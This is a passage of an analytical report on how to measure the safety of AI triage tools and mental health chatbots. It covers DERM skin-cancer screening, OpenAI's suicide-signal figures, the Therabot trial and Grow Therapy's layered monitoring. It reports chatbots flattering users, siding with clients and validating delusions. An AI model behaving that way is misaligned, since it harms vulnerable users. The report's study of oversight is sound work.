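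The best independent check comes from a hospital in Salford, England, where dermatologists still reviewed every proposed discharge. *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* (Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) reports on the first 1,230 lesions. DERM detected 95.3% of biopsy-confirmed cancers, which implies that it missed seven of about 149. It had classed three of the seven as a precancerous condition, so those patients, one of whom had an invasive melanoma, still saw a dermatologist. It had classed the other four as benign, and those patients would have been discharged if a dermatologist had not reviewed their cases.

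The reviewers checked 311 patients for whom DERM had suggested a diagnosis, called in 80 of them for an examination, and found one cancer for every 20 people examined. That 5% yield is close to the 6% for urgent referrals generally, which suggests that these appointments were about as worthwhile as others on the pathway. The 95.3% figure may still be too high, because it leaves out any cancers that both DERM and the reviewers missed. Nobody took a biopsy from the 231 patients whom both had cleared.

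Earnshaw and colleagues conclude that removing human review may be premature. Their evidence supports caution, but it comes from one hospital, and three of the four cancers were basal cell carcinomas, which grow slowly and rarely spread. NICE's advisers estimated that a human reviewer would raise DERM's sensitivity from 95% to about 98%. In 10,000 urgent referrals with 600 cancers, that would cut the number missed from 30 to 12. But they also estimated that autonomous use could roughly halve the number of eligible patients sent on to a dermatologist. Dermatologists also miss cancers, and NICE found no evidence that DERM alone misses more than they do. Whether 18 extra missed cancers are acceptable depends on what happens to the patients who get the freed appointments, which nobody has measured.

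### What a triage gate would need

Before a triage tool sends people home without human review, a regulator needs to know what share of emergencies it misses. The most complete way to find out is to link the service's list of contacts to hospital, cancer and death records. In the opening example, the service would check the records of all 8,500 people it sent home. For chest pain, it might look for emergency admissions within a week, but for a mole it would need to follow the records for a year or more. Some admissions will be unrelated to the original complaint, so doctors who don't know what the tool advised should judge which ones it should have predicted.

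Records don't include people who get worse at home or go to a hospital outside the linked system, so the service should also contact a random sample of those it sent home. A sample can't replace the records, because if staff phoned 500 of the 8,500, there would be a 74% chance that they reached none of the five missed emergencies. They could improve the odds by sampling more heavily where misses are likely. Suppose four of the five were among the 850 people whom the tool came closest to sending onward. Following up all 850 would find those four, while a random sample of the same size would have about a 90% chance of finding no more than one of the five. Staff would still need to sample some of the other 7,650, because the tool can also miss emergencies in cases it rates as clearly safe to send home. They should also check the records of everyone they can't reach, since people who don't answer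 the phone may be in hospital or dead.

For skin lesions, the equivalent is to invite a random sample of discharged patients back for an examination. *Real-world performance of a CE Class III Artificial Intelligence*, a Skin Analytics poster by McLauchlan, Jacklin and colleagues, reports a negative predictive value of 99.5% for all skin cancers, or one cancer in every 200 lesions cleared. At that rate, dermatologists who examined 1,000 discharged patients, each with one lesion, would expect to find about five cancers. Finding 15 would be strong evidence that the published figure is too high.

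The gate should specify how many emergencies the tool must be tested on, because a sample of contacts can consist almost entirely of coughs and rashes. By the rule of three, showing that a tool misses fewer than 1% of emergencies takes about 300 emergencies without a miss. If 1% of contacts are emergencies, finding 300 takes about 30,000 contacts with complete follow-up.

Supporting the same claim for a particular group of patients would take far longer. If the group made up 5% of those contacts, it would take 600,000 contacts. None of the four studies that Alamoudi and colleagues found had compared accuracy between groups. In the ChatGPT Health test, when the diabetic ketoacidosis case included test results, the software under-triaged it in 4 of 8 answers for Black patients and 1 of 8 for white patients. A real disparity of that size would be very serious, but chance alone would produce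 a gap at least that large more than a quarter of the time.

Missed skin cancers are especially hard to measure in people from Black and Asian ethnic groups, who according to NICE account for less than 0.5% of skin cancer diagnoses in the UK. If the same were true of the 9,742 cancers in Skin Analytics' recent data, fewer than 50 would be in these groups. Even if DERM had caught every one, its true miss rate for them could still be as high as 6%. NICE recommends that a professional keep reviewing DERM's decisions for people with black or brown skin until there is more data. This is a sensible stage gate, because it lets the tool act alone for patients on whom it has been tested and keeps a human reviewer for the rest.

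The gate also has to limit over-triage, or a company could pass it by sending almost everyone to hospital. ChatGPT Health recommended too much care in 65% of its answers about patients who could safely have stayed at home, usually by telling them to see a doctor within weeks. One unnecessary appointment does little harm, but millions would make people who need a doctor wait longer.

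## Mental health tools: harms that are rare, delayed and hard to attribute

When someone's depression or delusions get worse over weeks of talking to a chatbot, there may be no record that mentions the chatbot, and experts may disagree about whether it did any harm. A missed heart attack is easier to trace because it usually leaves a hospital record, and doctors can mostly agree on what happened.

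### Why there is no equivalent of a crash report

Nobody has settled what counts as an incident. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, keeps a public monitor of harm from AI. Its *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026) is a single entry for a Danish study of 54,000 psychiatric patients, so anyone who counts entries gives that study the same weight as an event that hurt one person.

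Clinicians often disagree even about a single reply. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists agreed 71–77% of the time on whether replies to distressed users were desirable. Two people guessing at random would agree about half the time.

People who use these tools also tend to be at higher risk before they start. Suppose 14 in every 100,000 people die by suicide each year, but 140 in every 100,000 who sign up for a therapy chatbot would die by suicide without it. If the chatbot prevented a fifth of those deaths, its users would still die by suicide at eight times the general rate. A fair comparison therefore requires a group of similar people who didn't use the chatbot.

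Much of the use of chatbots for mental health happens outside any care service, so no clinic follows up the users. Singh, Vecchione and colleagues (2025), in *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices*, argue that chatbots regularly work as mental health tools whatever their developers call them, and that many developers choose labels such as "wellness" to avoid medical regulation. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who died after confiding her suicidal thoughts to a chatbot but not to her therapist, parents or best friend, so her therapist's notes could not have recorded those thoughts.

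Harm may also come weeks after the conversations that contributed to it. If a company stops recording harm to users after their last login, it will miss the people who got worse and left.

### Messages, conversations, users or person-years

The choice of exposure measure matters more here than in driving, where almost everyone accepts miles. A hypothetical support chatbot has 10,000 users over six months, and each user has 20 conversations of 30 messages. During that time, 400 users have a crisis, such as a period of active suicidal thoughts that they mention to the chatbot, and the chatbot fails to respond to 60 of them.

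| Exposure | Amount | Rate of missed crises |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 6 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| Conversations | 200,000 | 3 in 10,000 |
| Users | 10,000 | 6 in 1,000 |
| Person-years | 5,000 | 12 in 1,000 |
| Crises | 400 | 15 in 100 |

A company could truthfully advertise that its chatbot handles 99.999% of messages without missing a crisis, even though it misses more than one crisis in seven.

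Messages are an especially poor denominator because a company can lower the rate by making its chatbot more engaging. If users sent twice as many messages, the rate per message would halve even if the same 60 people got no help. Messages also differ in risk. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation grows longer, so a thousand short chats about exam nerves are poor evidence that the chatbot is safe at the two-hundredth message of a long chat.

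Person-years are the best of these measures for harm, because rates per person-year can be compared with death and hospital records and don't fall just because people use the chatbot more. The chatbot's ability to spot a crisis should be measured as the share of crises it detects, as with emergencies in triage.

### What OpenAI's figures show

OpenAI has published the best-known figures on how often people mention suicide to a chatbot. In October 2025 it estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It found explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent in 0.05% of messages. It also found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of weekly users, some of whom also showed signs of suicidal planning or intent.

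By February 2026 ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If 0.15% of them still showed signs of suicidal planning or intent, that was about 1.35 million people a week. OpenAI's *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI*, from October, gives a total of 1.2 billion users. If that is also a weekly count, the same share would be 1.8 million people. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*, from May 2026, describes new safeguards but gives no newer share.

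A weekly share can't be converted into a yearly one without knowing how many people reappear from week to week. The yearly share would still be 0.15% if the same people showed these signs every week, but 7.8% if they were different people each week.

The figures also depend on the detector's accuracy. Suppose 1 user in 1,000 is planning suicide, and the software detects 90% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 0.19% of users, nearly twice the true share, and more than half of those flagged would be false alarms. OpenAI makes the same point using the example of testing for a rare disease.

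Most importantly, the figures describe only what people typed. They don't show whether ChatGPT made those people better or worse, or how many went on to harm themselves. At the American suicide rate, about 2,400 of any 900 million people would die by suicide in an average week even if chatbots had no effect. Some of them will have used ChatGPT shortly beforehand simply because so many people do.

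### How many people it would take to detect a rise in suicides

The American suicide rate was 14.2 per 100,000 people in 2022, according to *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a review of research on chatbots. If a chatbot raised its users' rate by 20%, from about 14 to 16.8, there would be 28 extra deaths a year for every million users.

To detect this, researchers could compare users with an equally large group of similar people who don't use the chatbot. If *D* people die in total, split roughly evenly between the groups, the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio between the two rates is about 2/√D. For an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5% significance level, the logarithm of 1.2 has to be 1.96 + 0.842 standard errors. Solving for *D* gives

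D = 4 × (1.96 + 0.842)² / (ln 1.2)² ≈ 940 deaths

This calculation uses 1.96 because a chatbot could plausibly raise or lower the suicide rate. The RAND-style calculation for driving used 1.645 because it tested only for an improvement. With an average suicide rate of 15.4 per 100,000 across the two groups, observing 940 deaths would take about 6.1 million person-years, or roughly 3 million users and 3 million non-users followed for a year.

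| Rise in the suicide rate | Deaths needed | Person-years if the usual rate is 14 per 100,000 | Person-years if it is 140 per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 940 | 6.1 million | 610,000 |
| 50% | 190 | 1.1 million | 110,000 |
| 100% | 65 | 310,000 | 31,000 |

Studying people at high risk requires far less exposure, but a specialised therapy app would still struggle to find 610,000 person-years.

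ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users accumulate 3 million person-years in little more than a day, but OpenAI does not routinely learn which of them have died, and there is no obvious comparison group. If people who confide in chatbots are already 20% more likely to die by suicide, comparing them with non-users would show a 20% higher rate even if the chatbot had no effect. More data would make that estimate more precise without removing the bias. OpenAI could release a new safeguard to randomly chosen users first, then use death records to compare deaths in the two groups. That would raise serious privacy questions, but it would at least test whether the safeguard saves lives.

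### Therabot and later trials

Trials of therapy chatbots can realistically aim to measure benefits and common problems. The best-known trial tested Dartmouth's Therabot in 210 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety, or at high risk of an eating disorder. Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau recruited them through advertisements on Meta's platforms, then randomly assigned 106 to get Therabot immediately and 104 to a waiting list. For four weeks, the app prompted the first group to use it, and they could continue without prompts for another four.

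Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that users of the chatbot Therabot had average reductions of 51% in depression symptoms, 31% in anxiety and 19% in concerns about weight and body image. These figures compare users' symptoms before and after treatment. Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) reports that after four weeks, depression scores had fallen by 6.13 points on a 27-point scale among Therabot users and by 2.63 among people on a waiting list. The difference of 3.5 points is a real benefit, but people on the waiting list improved over 40% as much as Therabot users. The trial had no comparison group treated by therapists, so the researchers' claim that the results match ordinary therapy rests on other studies.

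MedPath reports that Jacobson, the senior researcher, personally monitored all the messages in the Therabot trial. Staff stepped in 15 times because of safety concerns, such as a participant expressing suicidal thoughts, and 13 times because Therabot had responded inappropriately, for instance by giving medical advice. Participants sent an average of 260 messages each, so staff intervened about once for every 1,000 messages, or 26 times for every 100 participants. *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care*, a report on a later pilot, describes the Therabot trial as having no adverse events. Both accounts can be true, because staff may have prevented the harm, but a regulator who read only the second would not learn how often staff had to act.

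The trial covered about 32 person-years across both groups, roughly 1/190,000 of what the suicide calculation requires. A pilot described in *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (2025) followed 299 adults for up to 12 months, so it covered at most 299 person-years.

Later trials have used stronger comparators. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, randomly assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT, or questionnaires alone. The ChatGPT group is useful because many people would otherwise use ChatGPT. *AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms* compared a chatbot with human therapists but allowed people to use the chatbot only in scheduled sessions. This limit makes the comparison fairer but excludes the unsupervised late-night use that Dartmouth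 researchers observed with Therabot, which may be both the most valuable and the most dangerous kind of use.

Some pilots have reported very few problems. In the student pilot, therapists could watch the conversations, and the system raised no alerts. In *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, 8% of participants triggered an alert. Staff reviewed every alert within two hours, and none met the criteria for contacting the participant.

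*Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026) reports a much higher rate with a chatbot called Sona. In the study's second phase, 172 of 650 participants (26%) triggered at least one alert within 30 days. The researchers had selected people with at least mild symptoms and also used a questionnaire that asks directly about thoughts of death or self-harm. Only 50 of the 284 alerts came from conversations. A company that monitors only what people type to its chatbot may therefore miss many who would disclose such thoughts if asked.

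Clinicians first tried to contact people about 12 minutes after an alert, on average, but reached only 73 of the 172. In the first phase they had reached 25 of 81. Having a human on call is a weaker safeguard if most people at risk don't answer. The study did not establish whether the calls improved anyone's outcome.

### Grow Therapy's 350,000 conversations

Grow Therapy, an American company that connects patients with therapists, offers an AI coach for use between therapy sessions. In *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health*, Scult, Havlik and colleagues (2026) describe how the company supervised 352,649 conversations over ten months. They reject having a clinician review every reply and propose three layers of oversight instead. Three of the five authors work for Grow Therapy.

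The first layer comes before release. Psychologists write instructions that confine the software to coaching, so it may help a client practise a skill but may not diagnose, discuss changes to medication or handle a crisis. The company then tests each version on simulated clients, including one who asks for help with anxiety and only gradually reveals taking more medication than prescribed. Outside security specialists also try to make the software break its rules.

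In the second layer, a separate language model checks each message during a conversation for signs of danger, such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis or domestic violence. For milder concerns, the coach asks about safety and suggests resources. For serious ones, the system pauses the conversation, displays a crisis line and alerts the client's therapist, who decides whether the client may use the coach again.

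In the third layer, another model scores every conversation, and clinicians read some of them. They prioritize conversations with safety alerts, low scores or unusual length, and add a random sample of the rest.

The clinicians' reading led to at least two changes. They noticed that the safety model was sending people with panic-like symptoms to crisis services unnecessarily, so the company adjusted the model's thresholds. They also found that the coach tended to side with clients in their quarrels. Its memory of earlier conversation seemed to make this worse, because the coach gradually adopted the client's view of events. The company shortened that memory, and scores for resisting flattery improved. The company might not have found the cause from an automated score alone.

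The first change is harder to assess. Scult and colleagues report that it reduced false alarms without weakening detection, but give no figures. As in triage, false alarms are easier to notice than misses. If the detector missed a crisis in one of every 10,000 conversations, it would have missed about 35 in total, but a random sample of 1,000 conversations would have about a 90% chance of containing none of them. A company that learns mostly from the errors it notices will tend to make its detector less sensitive.

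Reviewers judged flagged conversations to be poor about four times as often as unflagged ones. The share of poor conversations the system catches depends on how many it flags, which the paper doesn't report. It would catch only 31% of the poor ones if it flagged 10% of all conversations, and 57% if it flagged 25%.

The scoring model also rated 62% of conversations as ending with the client sounding more positive or hopeful. This is weak evidence of benefit, because people may well feel better after a chat and worse by the next week. Scult and colleagues give no count of crises, missed crises or harms. Their account is useful evidence that the company can find and fix problems, but without those counts, the 350,000 conversations can't put an upper limit on the risk of harm.

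### Health records and reports of harm

To look for harm from chatbots, a team at Aarhus University in Denmark searched over ten million notes from the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings (PsyPost). They found 181 notes that mentioned chatbots (Futurism). In 38 patients, chatbot use seemed to have made the illness worse, most often by contributing to delusions, suicidal thoughts or eating disorders (Aarhus University's *New research*).

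The 38 cases amount to 0.07% of the 54,000 patients, but this is not a rate of harm. Many of the patients may never have used a chatbot, which would make the rate among users higher. Staff didn't routinely ask about chatbots, so the search would miss most cases that patients kept to themselves. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, one of the researchers, called the 38 cases "the tip of the iceberg" in Healthcare in Europe, and attributed part of the rise over time to greater awareness among staff. But a note that links a chatbot to a relapse is one clinician's impression, and the patient might have relapsed anyway.

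*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 accounts sent to a support group for people harmed by chatbots. About half came from users and half from relatives, partners and others. Clinicians identified delusions in 102 accounts, and in 50 of those the chatbot had reportedly validated the person's beliefs. Four accounts described a death by suicide.

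These people came forward because they believed a chatbot had caused harm, so, as Morrin and colleagues make clear, the study can't show how common such harm is or whether chatbots cause it. Even the count of delusions is uncertain, because the two clinicians who rated each account agreed on it only 71% of the time. The accounts still suggest that an eight-week trial might end too early to detect the problem, since users had typically been talking to chatbots for about a year. Accounts from other people also mentioned a loss of insight far more often than users' own accounts did, which suggests that asking only users will miss some of the worst cases.

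Most of the harms with a reported start date began between April and September 2025. In April, OpenAI introduced memory across chats and acknowledged that an update had made one of its models excessively flattering. The timing is consistent with these changes having contributed, but chatbot use was also growing, and most accounts gave no date.

Case reports show how hard it is to separate causes. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old with psychosis who spent more and more evenings talking to an AI while medication was helping only a little. The conversations may have fed his delusions, or his illness may have led him to seek them out. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, clinicians judged the chatbot to be one of several factors, but not the main one. An audit at a Nigerian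 clinic, *AI-Related Stress and Suicidal Tendencies in a Primary Care Cohort*, found that 3 of 12 patients with AI-related stress (95% interval 9% to 53%) reported worse suicidal thoughts after distressing exchanges with chatbots. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, concludes that evidence of this kind cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

That seems right, but doctors don't need proof of cause to give cautious advice. Østergaard urges people with severe illnesses such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder to be careful with chatbots, and they give up little by following that advice.

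### Measuring something more common than death

Because deaths are so rare, companies and researchers measure other things, often using simulated patients because they are quick and put nobody at risk. OpenAI reported in May 2026 that safe responses to suicide and self-harm had improved by 50% in long simulated conversations. It didn't give the starting point, so the rate could have risen from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. OpenAI also deliberately chooses difficult cases for such tests, so the results don't show how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use.

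None of the studies discussed here shows that a chatbot that scores better in tests with simulated patients harms fewer real ones. Morrin and colleagues observe that most such tests aren't informed by data on real harm. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues that the tests should follow a user's condition over time, because people tend to drift into delusions or crisis over days or weeks. A test built from the 185 accounts might do this by simulating a user who talks to the chatbot daily for months and slowly becomes convinced that it is conscious, the most common theme among the delusions.

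Simulating a crisis tests the whole product, including the alerts that should bring in a human. The nonprofit Common Sense Media created more than ten test accounts for ChatGPT's teen mode, linked to parents' accounts, and used them to discuss suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that alerts to parents often came late or not at all. OpenAI replied that parental controls can take hours to activate and that most of the tests may have ended before then. Common Sense Media answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough, and that none had produced a timely alert. Publishing how long each account had been linked would settle most of this dispute.

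Glasner and colleagues cite a larger test in which none of 29 chatbots met the testers' criteria for handling suicidal thoughts acceptably. These results deserve more weight than a general quality score because missing a crisis could clearly lead to harm. But neither test followed real users to learn whether they did worse when a chatbot missed their crisis than when it caught it.

Worsening symptoms are closer to what patients care about, and trials already collect the data. Reporting only the average can hide them. If 90 of 100 users improve by 8 points and 10 get worse by 10, the average is an improvement of 6.2 points. A trial should report how many people in each group got substantially worse, including those who stopped using the app. In ordinary care, people who report frequent thoughts of death on a depression questionnaire are more likely to attempt suicide later. The link is too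 weak to predict who will do so, and none of the chatbot trials tests whether a change in score after using a chatbot is linked to the same risk.

Hospitals record emergency visits whether or not the patient blames a chatbot. If 2% of users had a psychiatric emergency visit each year, detecting a 20% rise would take about 43,000 person-years instead of 6 million. A visit for a suicide attempt is itself a serious harm, so no further study has to link such visits to harm. Other visits are ambiguous, because a good chatbot should send some people to hospital. Doctors would need to judge how ill the patients were on arrival, without knowing who had used the chatbot. Hospital admission was a common outcome in the 185 accounts, but those accounts have no comparison group, and the trials discussed here were too small to compare rates of emergency visits.

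Dependence is harder to define. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Surveys have linked heavier use to worse mental health, and 42 of Morrin and colleagues' 185 accounts described intensive use. None of the other softer measures has as direct a link to harm, but this one is only a correlation, and lonely or distressed people may use chatbots more. Attachment can also be a sign of success. The Dartmouth team counted it in Therabot's favour that participants formed a bond with it comparable to that between patients and therapists. Withdrawal from friends, lost sleep and failed attempts to cut down are probably better warning signs than attachment or hours of use.

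### Whether a clinician has to stay responsible

Some researchers therefore conclude that a clinician must remain responsible for each patient. Michael Heinz, the Therabot trial's first author, said that "no generative AI agent is ready to operate fully autonomously in mental health", because users may bring a wide range of dangerous situations. The usual reason for relaxing supervision is missing if nobody can measure the worst harms before removing the clinician, or notice them quickly afterwards. Utah's Legion pilot hands patients with suicidal thoughts to a clinician for the same reason.

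Others would allow limited autonomy with close monitoring. Jacobson estimates that there are 1,600 Americans with depression or anxiety for every available provider, and many of them already use chatbots that no clinician oversees. On this view, a tested chatbot that pauses in a crisis is better than what those people have now. Scult and colleagues add that reviewing everything would fail because reviewers lose concentration.

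Their argument about concentration is stronger than their argument about scale. If reading a conversation took five minutes, about 17 people working full time could have read all of the Grow Therapy coach's conversations from those ten months, which seems possible for a network of more than 25,000 clinicians. Scale is prohibitive for ChatGPT, because spending half an hour on each of 1.35 million people a week would take about 17,000 full-time clinicians. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* reports that the small group reviewing disturbing messages at OpenAI can't keep up.

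The two positions are closer than they sound, because a clinician can be responsible for a patient without reading every message. Each Grow Therapy client has a therapist who can see the conversations, receives the alerts and can switch the coach off. The evidence for this arrangement is stronger than the evidence for a chatbot that treats people on its own, although nobody has shown that the arrangement prevents harm. Some clients may also confide less in the coach if they know their therapist could be reading. Jacobson thinks participants opened up to Therabot partly because they didn't expect it to judge them.

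The arrangement also doesn't help people who have no therapist, and they are the main reason for wanting autonomous tools. A company could hire its own clinicians to respond to alerts, as Sona's company did, but they would be calling strangers, and Sona's clinicians failed to reach more than half of the people they called. For these users, a cautious first stage might admit only adults with mild symptoms, exclude anyone with current suicidal thoughts or a history of psychosis or mania, and require a relative or friend as an emergency contact. The company would also have to follow up with everyone who stopped using the chatbot.
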